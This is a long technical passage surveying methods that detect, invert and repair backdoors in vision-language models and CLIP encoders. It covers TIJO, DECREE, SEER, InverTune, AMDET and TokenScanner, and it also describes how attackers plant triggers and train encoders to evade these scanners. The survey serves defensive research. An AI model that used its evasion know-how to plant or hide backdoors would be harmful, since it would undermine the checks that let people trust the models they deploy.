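Sur and colleagues also tried to turn v into a visible patch. They first run the detector on a clean image and keep its boxes fixed. Then they place a trial patch at the centre of the image and recompute the features of the same boxes. They use gradient descent to adjust the patch, minimizing the mean squared error between these features and the clean features plus v over the boxes that overlap the patch. Fixing the boxes prevents the detector from dropping the patch from its selection and allows gradients to reach the pixels.

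The reconstructed patches often look somewhat like the attacker's optimised patches, but they rarely activate the backdoor. The table shows how often they do in dual-key models with optimised patches, for three of the ten architectures. In each case, Sur and colleagues also added the recovered word to the question.

| Architecture | With the feature trigger | With the reconstructed patch |
|---|---|---|
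| BUTD, efficient version | 95% | 27% |
| BAN8 | 96% | 17% |
| NAS, large | 29% | 0% |

In the other seven architectures, the patch worked on at most 7% of inputs. Its resemblance to the original is also weak evidence of what the attacker did, because a given detector's reconstructions look alike whether the original was a plain square or an optimised patch. Sur and colleagues attribute this to the detector's feature space. The high figures for BUTD and BAN8 are also hard to interpret, because clean models of these designs often have natural triggers.

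The recovered word is more useful than the recovered image trigger. It matched the attacker's word in 75.6% of dual-key models, and some of the misses were close, such as "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying". Others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool". A defender often learns the exact text trigger, but for the image trigger has only a vector and a picture that usually does not work.

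### What TIJO takes for granted

TIJO needs a list of possible target answers and runs a 15-step search for each one. Walmer and colleagues avoided the 1,000 most common answers when choosing targets for TrojVQA, so the list has more than 1,000 answers and each model requires as many searches.

The method also assumes that the detector is clean. In Walmer and colleagues' scenario, the detector comes from a trusted third party and the attacker cannot change it. If an attacker did change the detector, a patch could make it output the ordinary features of some other object. TIJO starts from the detector's output, so it would probably find nothing unusual in the rest of the model.

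Training the classifier requires many models that the defender knows to be clean or backdoored. For dual-key backdoors, Sur and colleagues trained on 320 such models. Walmer and colleagues used over 4,000 hours of GPU time for their study and the model collection. A defender with a single model of a new architecture has no such training set, and losses from other architectures may not be reliable for classifying it.

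Every text trigger in TrojVQA is one word at the start of the question, and TIJO looks for one token in the same place. These results therefore do not show how well it would find a longer phrase or a word elsewhere in the question.

Sur and colleagues left to future work the problem of attackers who know about TIJO and try to evade it. Such attacks exist for other inversion methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one, GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient-based searches fail to find the trigger. The report covers a US intelligence research programme that also funded TIJO.

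### Dual-key backdoors in generative models

Attackers can plant dual-key backdoors in generative VLMs too. *BackdoorVLM* tested one in LLaVA-1.5 with about 1% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate was 98.4% when the target was to describe every triggered image as if it were one particular other image, but 36.4% when the target was to replace one concept with another.

The benchmark also showed that when a backdoor has two triggers, the text trigger usually overwhelms the image trigger, as in Walmer and colleagues' first attempt. A search over text alone might therefore find some of these backdoors. But counterexamples in the training data made VQA models depend on both triggers, and an attacker could try the same with LLaVA.

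As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that recovers both triggers from a generative VLM. Reese and colleagues' January account of trigger inversion for VLMs describes only TIJO. The closest work is *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which has two providers train the same model, then searches for an image pattern that makes the two resulting models behave differently. The method covers generative VLMs but reconstructs only an image trigger, so it should miss a backdoor that also needs a particular word.

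Other recent methods solve different problems:

- For dual encoders, *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs an image trigger, and *Assimilation Matters* (2025) searches for triggers in the text encoder. SEER does search images and text jointly, but the text it looks for is the attacker's target, not a second trigger.
- For generative VLMs, EntropyScan by Ge and colleagues and the method that Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) present in *HalluProbe* try to detect a backdoor without reconstructing a trigger.
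- *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* tests its defence against dual-key triggers, but the defender has to control the training.

Joint inversion should be easier in one respect in a model like LLaVA than in the older VQA models. LLaVA has no object detector that might discard the patch, so gradients can flow from the answer back to the pixels. A defender could therefore optimise a patch and a word directly.

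Searching in feature space could produce natural triggers even more often in LLaVA than in VQA models. Image vectors and word vectors share one sequence in LLaVA, so a vector that the search can change freely might act like a typed instruction to give the candidate answer, and even a clean model might follow it. Restricting the search to real pixels would reduce this risk but not remove it, since an image can also produce vectors that act like words.

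The sweep over answers is harder to replace. TIJO's objective includes a candidate answer y, and the method uses the lowest loss across all candidates as evidence of a backdoor. For a model that writes free text, the defender would need either a short list of likely targets or an objective that doesn't require a specific target.

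## How is an image trigger reconstructed through an encoder when the target is unknown?

An image encoder such as CLIP's outputs embeddings, so a scanner cannot try each answer in a list, as TIJO does. However, a backdoor in an encoder usually causes embedding collapse, in which the trigger moves every image to nearly the same point in embedding space, whatever the image shows. A scanner can search for this effect without knowing the target.

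### Embedding collapse

Attacks such as BadEncoder train the encoder to pull all triggered images towards the embedding of one chosen image, so the triggered images' embeddings also end up close to one another. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured this collapse on 1,024 random photographs from CIFAR-10 in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the embeddings.

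| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Without the trigger, the two encoders look much the same. With it, the backdoored encoder hardly distinguishes one photograph from another.

A defender could instead train a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan the classifier with Neural Cleanse. Feng and colleagues tried this on an encoder whose target was a photograph of the digit one from the SVHN dataset. A classifier trained on SVHN had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2. Classifiers trained on the same encoder for everyday objects and traffic signs had indices of 1.23 and 1.49, so the scan detected the backdoor only when the classifier's task happened to match the attacker's. The method also doesn't apply when people use CLIP by writing one sentence per class, because there is no trained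 classifier to scan.

### DECREE: the smallest trigger that makes images alike

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches the encoder directly. It stamps a trial trigger on clean images using a mask m and a pattern Δ, as Neural Cleanse does, but it replaces the classification loss with a condition on the embeddings:

minimise over m and Δ: ‖m‖₁, subject to: average of cos(E(x'ₚ), E(x'_q)) > 0.99.

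Here E is the encoder, x'ₚ and x'_q are two images with the trial trigger on them, and the average is over all pairs in a batch. The condition does not include a class, caption or target embedding. The search can cluster the images' embeddings anywhere in the embedding space, and in a backdoored encoder they should cluster most easily at the attacker's target.

A clean encoder can also meet the condition, because a trigger that covers the whole image makes all the images identical, and so their embeddings too. DECREE therefore judges an encoder by the size of the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Neural Cleanse compares the masks for different classes, but DECREE finds only one trigger per encoder, so it uses a fixed threshold. Its score, PL¹, is the L1 norm of the recovered trigger divided by the largest L1 norm an input image can have. DECREE flags the encoder if the score is below 0.1,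 which means roughly that the trigger takes up less than a tenth of the image.

For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a norm of about 307. In one test, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, which covers 9.8% of such an image. The recovered trigger had a norm of 114 and a score of 0.037. When the square covered 19.1% of the image, the score was still only 0.049. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so the threshold can detect triggers that cover more than a tenth of the image.

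The method needs little data. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 unlabelled images, but 50 gave almost the same score. The images don't have to come from the encoder's training set, which matters for CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not released. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

DECREE found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. On CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, it found all 36 backdoors with an image target and 33 of the 36 with a text target, with no false alarms. The three it missed all had the target word "one". To plant a text target, the attacker pairs triggered images with many captions containing the word, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of the one". Feng and colleagues suggest that this makes the embeddings of triggered images less concentrated than a single target image does. A slightly higher threshold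 would have caught these three, but a defender would have to know which kind of attack to expect before choosing it.

These results are for strong backdoors with patch triggers. Feng and colleagues included an encoder with an image target only if the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99%. In their tests of other attacks, DECREE detected one with a patch trigger (a score of about 0.08) but missed CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image (about 0.23). Triggers are even harder to detect when they are concepts, such as a clock or a mirror in the photograph. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes ten CLIP models with such triggers. DECREE detected none of them, and SSL-Cleanse, another encoder scanner, detected one.

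An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to evade it by keeping the embeddings of triggered images apart. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for similar triggered embeddings to the attacker's training loss. With a mild penalty, the average score was 0.084, so DECREE still flagged the encoders, and the ASR was 93.6%. A stronger penalty raised the score to 0.140, high enough to escape detection, but the ASR fell to 69.9%. These embeddings cannot all be close to the target and far from one another, so evading DECREE this way weakens the backdoor.

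### SEER: searching for the target as well

DECREE can detect a collapse but does not identify the target. In a dual encoder, the text encoder can help, because it places words in the same space as images. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, use this to search for the trigger and the target text together. They minimise

L(m, Δ, F) = (1 − S) + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖F − F₀‖₂

where F is a trial embedding for the target text, and S is the average cosine similarity between F and the embeddings of the triggered images. The first term pulls the images and F together. The second keeps the trigger small, and the third keeps F near its starting point F₀, so that it stays in a plausible region for text.

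1. Run the text encoder on all 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, which are words and pieces of words. Their mean embedding is F₀. Set every value in the mask and the pattern to 0.5.
2. Adjust m, Δ and F together by gradient descent, using 5,000 clean photographs.
3. After each iteration, rank the vocabulary by similarity to F. The entry at the top is the suspected target.
4. Compute an anomaly index from S, and flag the model if the index is above 3.

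Because F can move gradually through the space, one search replaces 49,152 separate ones. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Neural Cleanse would need about 20 days to try every entry, while SEER scanned a CLIP model in under ten minutes. Searches that started from a random F often got stuck in a poor solution. In a model with the target "airplanes", that word rose from 34,662nd in the ranking to first after one iteration, with related words close behind. In the clean version of the model, the top words were less related to one another and kept changing.

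The anomaly index is −log(1 − S), with a natural logarithm. The threshold index of 3 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. The logarithm spreads out similarities close to 1, so 0.90 gives an index of 2.3 and 0.98 gives 3.9.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten backdoored and ten clean CLIP models in each of five settings. ResNet and ViT are families of image encoders.

| Attack | Image encoder | Backdoors found | Target text identified | Mean index, clean | Mean index, backdoored |
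|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 4×4 patch | ResNet-101 | 10 | 10 | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| BadNets, 16×16 patch | ViT-B/16 | 10 | 10 | 2.63 | 4.20 |
| Blended | ViT-B/32 | 10 | 10 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
| Patch in random positions | ResNet-50x16 | 8 | 8 | 1.78 | 4.34 |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-50 | 8 | 7 | 2.32 | 3.25 |

SEER found 46 of the 50 backdoored models, identified the target text in 45, and flagged none of the 50 clean models. But Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing the indices of clean and backdoored models, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how often SEER would flag a new clean model. The clean ViT-B/16 models had an average index of 2.63, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.93.

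That is a high similarity for a model without a backdoor, probably because F can move towards the images as well as the images towards F. SEER therefore measures much the same thing as DECREE. If all embeddings have length 1, the best F points in the direction of their mean, and S is the length of that mean. The average similarity over all pairs of images (counting each image with itself, as DECREE's formula does) is the square of that length. Leaving aside the λ₂ term, SEER's threshold of S = 0.95 corresponds to an average pairwise similarity of 0.90, and DECREE's condition of 0.99 corresponds to an index of 5.3. DECREE requires the same high similarity in every encoder and compares trigger sizes, while SEER discourages large triggers and compares similarities. This may be why SEER found all ten Blended models, even though the Blended trigger fills the whole image.

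The recovered text is often approximate. SEER ranks single vocabulary entries, so it cannot return a phrase. It returned "table" for the target "on a table" and "stop" for "stop sign". For the target "basketball", the top entry at one patch size was "nba". An inspector would learn the target's subject from any of these, but not its wording. When Zhu and colleagues planted eight backdoors with different targets in one model, SEER flagged the model, but its top-ranked text matched only one target. Finding one target therefore does not rule out others.

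SEER also relies on the text encoder, but in these tests the attacker changed only the image encoder. If the attacker had changed the text encoder too, the ranking would have compared F with embeddings the attacker had influenced.

### InverTune: from the target to a repair

After a scan finds a backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-101 CLIP model, the attack success rate fell only from 96.8% to 95.9%. To remove the backdoor from CLIP, *InverTune* (NDSS 2026) identifies the target, reconstructs a trigger for it, and then retrains the neurons that respond to that trigger.

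To identify the target, the method looks for a universal perturbation r, like those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that pushes as many images as possible into any wrong class:

maximise over r: average of [highest similarity to a wrong class's text − similarity to the right class's text].

In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong class to reach tends to be the attacker's target. The method therefore compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation r, and takes the class whose share grows most as the target. The developers tested this on BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP's image encoder that uses an optimised patch. (An attack on learned prompts has the same name.) The attacker's target was "mushroom", and out of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the model classified 6 as mushrooms without r and 48,623 with it.

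The results were less clear for other attacks. For WaNet, the share of "mushroom" grew by 26.4 percentage points and that of "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 26.0. For BadEncoder, "mushroom" came first with a gain of only 4.2 points. Clean networks can also produce one wrong label more than others, but in the clean CLIP model tested in the InverTune paper, that label changed from run to run, with "wool" in one and "desktop computer" in another.

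The perturbation leads to the target but differs from the trigger. In BadCLIP's embedding space, perturbed images and triggered images form two separate clusters, and neither overlaps with photographs of real mushrooms. Triggered images have an average similarity of only about 0.24 to the target text, but the attack succeeds because every other class's text is further away. This suggests that when SEER reaches a similarity above 0.95, its F is no longer where a real text would be. F has probably moved to where the triggered images are, and the ranking works because the target word is still the nearest entry.

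With the target known, the method reconstructs a trigger by minimising a weighted sum of four losses:

5·L_align + 0.5·L_emb + L_sim + 0.01·‖m‖₁

- L_align is small when the triggered image matches the target text better than it matches the other classes' texts.
- L_emb is the distance between the triggered image's embedding and the original image's embedding.
- L_sim is small when the two images look alike.
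- ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask, as before.

In the developers' tests of six attacks, the reconstructed triggers had an attack success rate of 76% to 91%, compared with 80% to 98% for the originals. For patch attacks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the attacker's patch.

The repair compares each neuron's activation on clean and triggered images. It selects the layers where the activations differ most, and within them the neurons that react most strongly. In a ResNet-50 encoder, nearly all the difference was in the last of four blocks, while in ViT encoders it was in the middle layers. The method then fine-tunes only the selected neurons for 200 steps on a batch of 64 images, so that they react to a triggered image as they do to a clean one. A second loss term keeps the model's image-text similarities on clean images close to their original values.

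For BadCLIP, this lowered the ASR from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The best of the four other defences the developers tested left an ASR of 17.78%. When they replaced the reconstructed trigger with the universal perturbation, the ASR fell only to 54.33%.

The repair also depends on choosing the right target. When the developers deliberately used "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the attack success rate after repair was 0.97%, so a closely related target was good enough. The rate was 49.38% with "maillot", which ranked third, and 78.88% with "bee", which was chosen at random.

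The method chooses the target from the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, which is a weakness, although one search covers the whole list. The developers argue that a target outside the list will usually be closely related to a name on it. That is plausible for animals and household objects, but less so for a slogan or a politician's name.

When one model had four backdoors, one round of repair left the ASR above 20% for three of the four targets, and a second round brought it below 3% for all four.

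InverTune measures how well its method repairs models, but not how well it tells backdoored models from clean ones. On a clean CLIP model, the reconstructed triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images, and the paper suggests that this contrast with backdoored models could help with detection. Repairing the clean model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A user with 50,000 clean images and about two hours on one graphics card could therefore repair a suspect encoder without first deciding whether it is backdoored.

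That would also help with backdoors that nobody planted. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, 2025) found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public set of captioned images, and report that a popular model from the OpenCLIP project had learned it. A scanner could be right to flag this model even though nobody had attacked it.

### What an encoder scan shows about a generative VLM

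*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the developers of LLaVA-1.5 (which uses CLIP's image encoder) and MiniGPT-4 (which uses EVA) froze the encoder while they trained the rest of the model. A backdoor in the encoder would therefore have remained unchanged. Liu and Zhang planted one in the encoder of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, then used that encoder in the larger version without further training, and the attack success rate was still 100%.

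But a generative VLM uses the encoder differently. To classify an image, CLIP summarises it in a single embedding, often of 512 numbers, while LLaVA's language model receives features for each region of the image, which can total more than 40,000 numbers. A backdoor that controls the embedding may have little effect on these regional features. Liu and Zhang tested two attacks that poison CLIP's training data, and measured how similar the features of triggered images became to those of a target image. In one encoder, the more effective attack raised the similarity from 0.23 to 0.27. In the other, neither attack raised it by as much as 0.01.

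A DECREE score therefore does not reliably predict what happens in the finished model. Liu and Zhang compared BadEncoder with their own attack, and counted an attack as successful when the VLM's caption of a triggered image contained the main subject of the target image.

| Encoder and generative VLM | Attack | ASR in the VLM | DECREE score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | BadEncoder | 2% | below 0.1 | Yes |
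| EVA in MiniGPT-4 | BadEncoder | 99% | below 0.1 | Yes |
| CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | Liu and Zhang's | 100% | 0.220 | No |
| EVA in MiniGPT-4 | Liu and Zhang's | 99% | 0.498 | No |

In the first row, DECREE correctly detects that someone altered the encoder, but the backdoor hardly works in LLaVA. The attack also damaged the encoder so much that LLaVA did poorly on ordinary images, which a user would notice. In the last two rows, DECREE misses backdoors that work almost every time. Liu and Zhang trained those encoders to respond like clean ones to every perturbation except the exact trigger, so a search for some other small trigger finds nothing unusual. They avoided detection without sacrificing attack success, unlike the attackers in Feng and colleagues' test.

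A search for collapse also assumes that the trigger replaces all of the image's content. Some backdoors, such as those in *BackdoorVLM* that swap one concept for another, change only part of it. The rest of the model's description of each image should still depend on that image, so the triggered images' embeddings would probably stay much further apart than DECREE requires.

Scanning the encoder cannot reveal a backdoor in the connector or the language model, which is a common case. Lyu and colleagues' BLIP-2 model has its backdoor in the Q-Former, which connects the encoder to the language model. Attacks that poison instruction data, such as VL-Trojan, change only the projector and the language model, so a scan of the encoder gives the same result as it did before the attack.

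A defender who has the official encoder can check for this case without a search by comparing its weights with those of the suspect model's encoder. If they are identical, nobody has altered the encoder since its release. Any backdoor must then be in another component or in the official release itself.

The same search could start from the projector's output instead of the encoder's, which would cover some backdoors in the connector. It would still not cover backdoors in the language model, which don't need collapse. The language model only has to learn to output a certain string when it receives certain image vectors, and the vectors for the rest of the image can stay as varied as before.

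Scans of dual encoders have similar blind spots. *Assimilation Matters* points out that DECREE does not look for text triggers. Jindal and colleagues describe backdoors in CLIP models that use learned prompts. The attacker changes only a small network that adjusts the prompt to each image, so both encoders stay untouched.

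## How are backdoors found in the text encoder or in learned prompts?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder or in a learned prompt without changing the image encoder. Some developers train learned prompts to replace a written phrase such as "a photo of a". AMDET, introduced in *Assimilation Matters*, scans text encoders, and CLIP-Inspector, by Jindal and colleagues, scans CLIP classifiers that use learned prompts.

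A backdoored text encoder affects every system that uses it. If the encoder gives any text containing the trigger "V" the embedding of "cat", an image search for that text returns cats. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, draws a cat. LLaVA is not affected, because it uses only CLIP's image encoder.

### Feature assimilation

AMDET looks for two kinds of backdoor, both triggered by text. In one, the attacker trains the encoder to map any text containing the trigger to the embedding of a target text. In the other, the encoder maps it to the embedding of a target image. In both cases, a second loss term keeps the embeddings of ordinary texts from changing.

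The text encoder produces one vector for each token in a prompt. In an ordinary prompt these vectors differ, since words like "man" and "glasses" mean different things. In a prompt with a trigger, they become nearly the same, an effect the researchers call feature assimilation. They measured it as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a prompt, using 375 ordinary and 375 triggered prompts. The triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, clearly higher than the ordinary ones. This similarity within a single prompt differs from DECREE's collapse, which is a similarity between different images.

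The attention weights cause this. In each layer, every token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to. In a clean encoder, most of the weight goes to the start token, a marker at the beginning of every prompt. In a backdoored encoder given the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger, most of the weight goes to "zzzz". During backdoor training, the weight shifted to the trigger almost in step with the rise in similarity.

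Tokens in ordinary prompts stay distinct even though they all attend to the start token. The researchers' proof accounts for this by assuming that the start token contributes only a small vector. As a simplified example, suppose two words each put 95% of their attention weight on a shared token and 5% on themselves, and all the vectors are perpendicular. If the words' own vectors and the shared token's vector all have length 1, the two weighted averages have a cosine similarity of 0.997. If the shared vector has length 0.05 instead, the similarity is 0.47. A trigger whose vector is as long as the words' own therefore makes their outputs nearly identical, while the start token's small vector leaves them distinct.

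The same research group had described a related effect in image generators. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. When the prompt contained a trigger, the other words' maps took on the same structure as the trigger's. Their method uses this effect to flag suspicious prompts as they arrive, so it cannot find a backdoor until someone types the trigger.

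### One free vector in place of a phrase

A scanner cannot try every phrase as a trigger, because CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 entries allows about 10¹⁴ three-token triggers, and the defender does not know the trigger's length. AMDET instead optimises a single vector v, which it inserts right after the start token. Since v does not have to match a real token, it can imitate the effect of a whole phrase.

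Write P for a prompt, P + v for the prompt with v inserted, f for the suspect encoder and f₀ for a reference model, which the researchers call the anchor. AMDET adds up three losses over many prompts and minimises the total:

- **Assimilation loss:** −Σ cos(fᵢ(P + v), fⱼ(P + v)), summed over all pairs of tokens i and j. It is low when v makes the tokens' vectors alike.
- **Deviation loss:** cos(f(P + v), f(P)). It is low when v moves the prompt's embedding far from where it was.
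- **Anchor loss:** cos(f(P + v), f₀(P + v)). It is low when v affects the suspect encoder differently from the reference model.

None of the three contains a target, so the defender needs no list of classes or captions. The paper gives the weight for each of the deviation and anchor losses as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another.

The defender needs about 4,000 prompts, which can come from a public collection or from a chatbot. During the search, AMDET repeatedly checks v on test prompts and flags the encoder once three conditions hold:

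1. In at least 99% of the prompts, the average similarity between tokens exceeds 0.8.
2. In at least 95%, the embeddings with and without v have a negative cosine similarity.
3. At least 80% of the curvature values around v are positive.

If the search ends before that happens, AMDET classifies the encoder as clean.

The scan gives an idea of the target but does not return the trigger's wording. When the researchers loaded v into Stable Diffusion, the pictures matched those the real trigger produced. An inspector could therefore see that the trigger makes an encoder turn every prompt into, say, a cat.

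### Separating natural triggers by curvature

The third condition is needed because the search also succeeds on clean encoders. In OpenAI's official CLIP, the researchers found a vector that made Stable Diffusion draw almost the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt said. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to the universal perturbations that fool clean image classifiers. The freedom of the search probably contributes, as it does in TIJO, and there may be no text a user could type that would produce this vector.

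To tell natural triggers from implanted ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around v:

1. Choose two perpendicular directions in embedding space, one of them the direction in which the loss falls fastest.
2. Compute the loss on a grid of points around v in the plane of these two directions.
3. At each interior point, estimate the second derivatives from the neighbouring points and put them in a 2-by-2 matrix, the Hessian.
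4. Compute the two eigenvalues of each matrix, and count what share of all eigenvalues is positive.

A positive eigenvalue means that the surface curves upwards in some direction. A bowl such as x² + y² has eigenvalues 2 and 2 everywhere, so its share of positive eigenvalues is 100%. A saddle such as x² − y² has 2 and −2, so its share is 50%. The researchers saw smooth, symmetrical bowls around implanted triggers and lopsided, irregular surfaces around natural ones.

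Their explanation is that backdoor training made the trigger an optimum, while the search only found the natural trigger afterwards. This is plausible but incomplete. Backdoor training mainly adjusts the encoder's weights to suit a fixed trigger, which does not guarantee that the trigger is a local optimum once the weights are fixed and the trigger can vary. A search that ran to completion in a clean encoder should also end at a local optimum. The evidence for the filter is therefore mostly empirical.

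Experiments on CLIP show how well it works at different thresholds:

| Required share of positive eigenvalues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 100% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 78.4% | 90.1% |

A stricter threshold removes some false alarms, but even with a 90% threshold, more than a fifth of the flagged encoders were clean. Curvature only partly separates natural triggers from implanted ones.

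### How well AMDET detects backdoored encoders

The main test used 3,600 encoders, half of them backdoored and half fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions. They came from the dual encoders CLIP, LongCLIP (a version of CLIP for longer texts) and SigLIP (whose training loss scores each image-text pair separately). The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long. The table gives the range over the two kinds of target. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

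| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.3–87.7% | 90.7–91.7% | 89.2–89.4% |
| LongCLIP | 87.9–88.3% | 94.7–98.0% | 91.1–92.9% |
| SigLIP | 100% | 78.7–79.7% | 88.1–88.7% |

AMDET's average F1 was 89.9%, and a scan took between five and six minutes on one graphics card. It never flagged a clean SigLIP encoder but missed about one in five backdoored ones. It missed fewer backdoored CLIP encoders but flagged about 13% of the clean ones, assuming the clean models were divided equally among the three encoder types.

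AMDET also recovered the target least accurately in SigLIP. The embedding that v produced had an average similarity of about 0.5 to the one the real trigger produced, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 in the other two encoders. The researchers suspect that SigLIP's training loss spreads embeddings out more, which would make the target harder to reach.

On CLIP, recall stayed above 90% at every trigger length, which supports the idea that one free vector can stand in for a phrase. Recall was about 80% when the attacker planted several triggers in one encoder, and it hardly fell when attackers trained their encoders to avoid assimilation.

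The researchers also removed each loss in turn, again on CLIP:

| Losses in the search | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.7% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| Without deviation | 55.8% | 100% | 71.6% |
| Without assimilation | 65.4% | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Without anchor | – | 0% | 0% |

Without the anchor loss, AMDET detected no backdoored encoders. (The paper lists a precision of 50% for this case, which is impossible when recall is zero.) Perhaps the search then settled on natural triggers, which the curvature condition rejected. A natural trigger that a fine-tuned encoder inherited from the official CLIP should affect both models alike, so the anchor loss steers the search away from it. AMDET therefore depends on a clean reference model, because if the reference has the same backdoor as the suspect, the anchor loss steers the search away from the backdoor too.

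Without the deviation loss, AMDET found every backdoored encoder, but nearly half of the encoders it flagged were clean. Even with all three losses, precision was 12 points lower than in the main test on CLIP. The F1 score of 85.1% may therefore be a better guide than 89.9% to how the method performs on other CLIP models.

### Text triggers that do not fit the assumptions

AMDET assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text that works in any prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a prompt's meaning instead of particular words. Many prompts can express the same meaning, so there may be no single vector that activates such a backdoor when added to an unrelated prompt.

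Not every backdoor produces assimilation. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, 2024) found no sign of it in the cross-attention maps of generators backdoored through Textual Inversion. In these backdoors, the attacker leaves the encoder's layers unchanged and learns a new input embedding for a phrase, so that "beautiful car", for example, produces a chow chow. AMDET would probably miss this backdoor too, because it inserts v after the token embedding lookup. It therefore never uses the embedding the attacker added, and the layers it tests are unaltered.

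### Scanning the vocabulary for the trigger word

A defender who has the original encoder can also look for the trigger word directly. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for LoRAs, small files of weight changes that users add to an image generator to teach it a style or a subject. (These are not the Liu and Zhang who attacked LLaVA's image encoder.) The method assumes that training on many prompts with the same trigger changes the model's response to that word more than to unrelated words.

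For a LoRA that alters the text encoder, the scan works as follows:

1. Put each token in CLIP's vocabulary into four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token.
2. Compute the token's vector with and without the LoRA, and measure the distance between the two.
3. Rank the tokens by distance. Those at the top are the suspected triggers.
4. Compare the largest distance with the largest distances for harmless LoRAs, and flag the LoRA if it is at or above their 90th percentile.

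The test set included 240 LoRAs that altered only the text encoder, with unusual Unicode characters as triggers. The scan flagged all of them and ranked the trigger first every time. It detected 96.6% of the full set of 840 backdoored LoRAs, some of which altered the image-generating network. It also flagged 10.95% of 840 harmless LoRAs from public websites, close to the 10% expected from a 90th-percentile threshold.

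This method is much faster than AMDET, taking about 3.4 seconds per LoRA, and it returns a word that the defender can test. It can handle some longer triggers because parts of a trigger, or related words, often activate the backdoor on their own. But it scores one token at a time, so it may miss a trigger sentence of common words that works only as a whole. It also needs harmless LoRAs for comparison. Few were publicly available for text encoders, so Liu and Zhang had to train 60 themselves. The distance in step 2 requires only two versions of an encoder, so the same scan could in principle compare a fully fine-tuned CLIP with the official release. However, ordinary fine-tuning might move many more tokens.

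A backdoor can also change the embeddings of prompts that contain no trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied an encoder in which the character "6" makes a generator produce black-and-white pictures. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the generator produced a colour picture. Compared with the clean encoder, the embeddings of prompts about black-and-white pictures had moved 9.4 times as far as those of unrelated prompts. The ratio was only 1.5 when the backdoor's target was a dog.

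This drift might help a defender find the target, since the prompts closest to it should move furthest. But a model legitimately fine-tuned on black-and-white photographs would probably also treat such prompts differently. Chen and Zhu compared backdoored encoders with clean originals, so their results do not show whether drift can distinguish a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning.

### A backdoor in the network that writes prompts

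Prompt learning replaces the words around each class name with a few vectors, which a developer trains on labelled images. In the CoCoOp method, a small two-layer network computes these vectors from the image's embedding, and the text encoder combines them with each class name. Training changes only this small network, not the image encoder or the text encoder.

*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a backdoor can be planted in this network alone. (InverTune's developers tested a different attack, also called BadCLIP.) The attacker is a company that trains prompts for customers and needs only 16 images per class. It trains the network together with the trigger, a faint noise pattern over the whole image. One loss term pushes predictions toward the target class on images with the pattern, and another pushes them toward the correct class on clean images.

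The trigger changes the text embeddings of the class names. Suppose the image is a photograph of a dog and the target class is "cat". The trigger barely changes the photograph's embedding, but it makes the small network output different prompt vectors, which move the text embedding for "cat" towards the photograph's embedding. Jindal and colleagues found that triggered images have embeddings much like those of clean images, while their prompt vectors form one tight cluster. DECREE looks for this kind of collapse in the image embeddings, but in this model it occurs in the prompts.

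The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.5% on the classes the attacker trained with and 99.0% on new ones. When Bai and colleagues used the same prompts for every image, the ASR was still 95.3% on the training classes but only 2.2% on new ones, because the trigger could no longer influence the text embeddings.

### CLIP-Inspector: how well does a faint trigger work?

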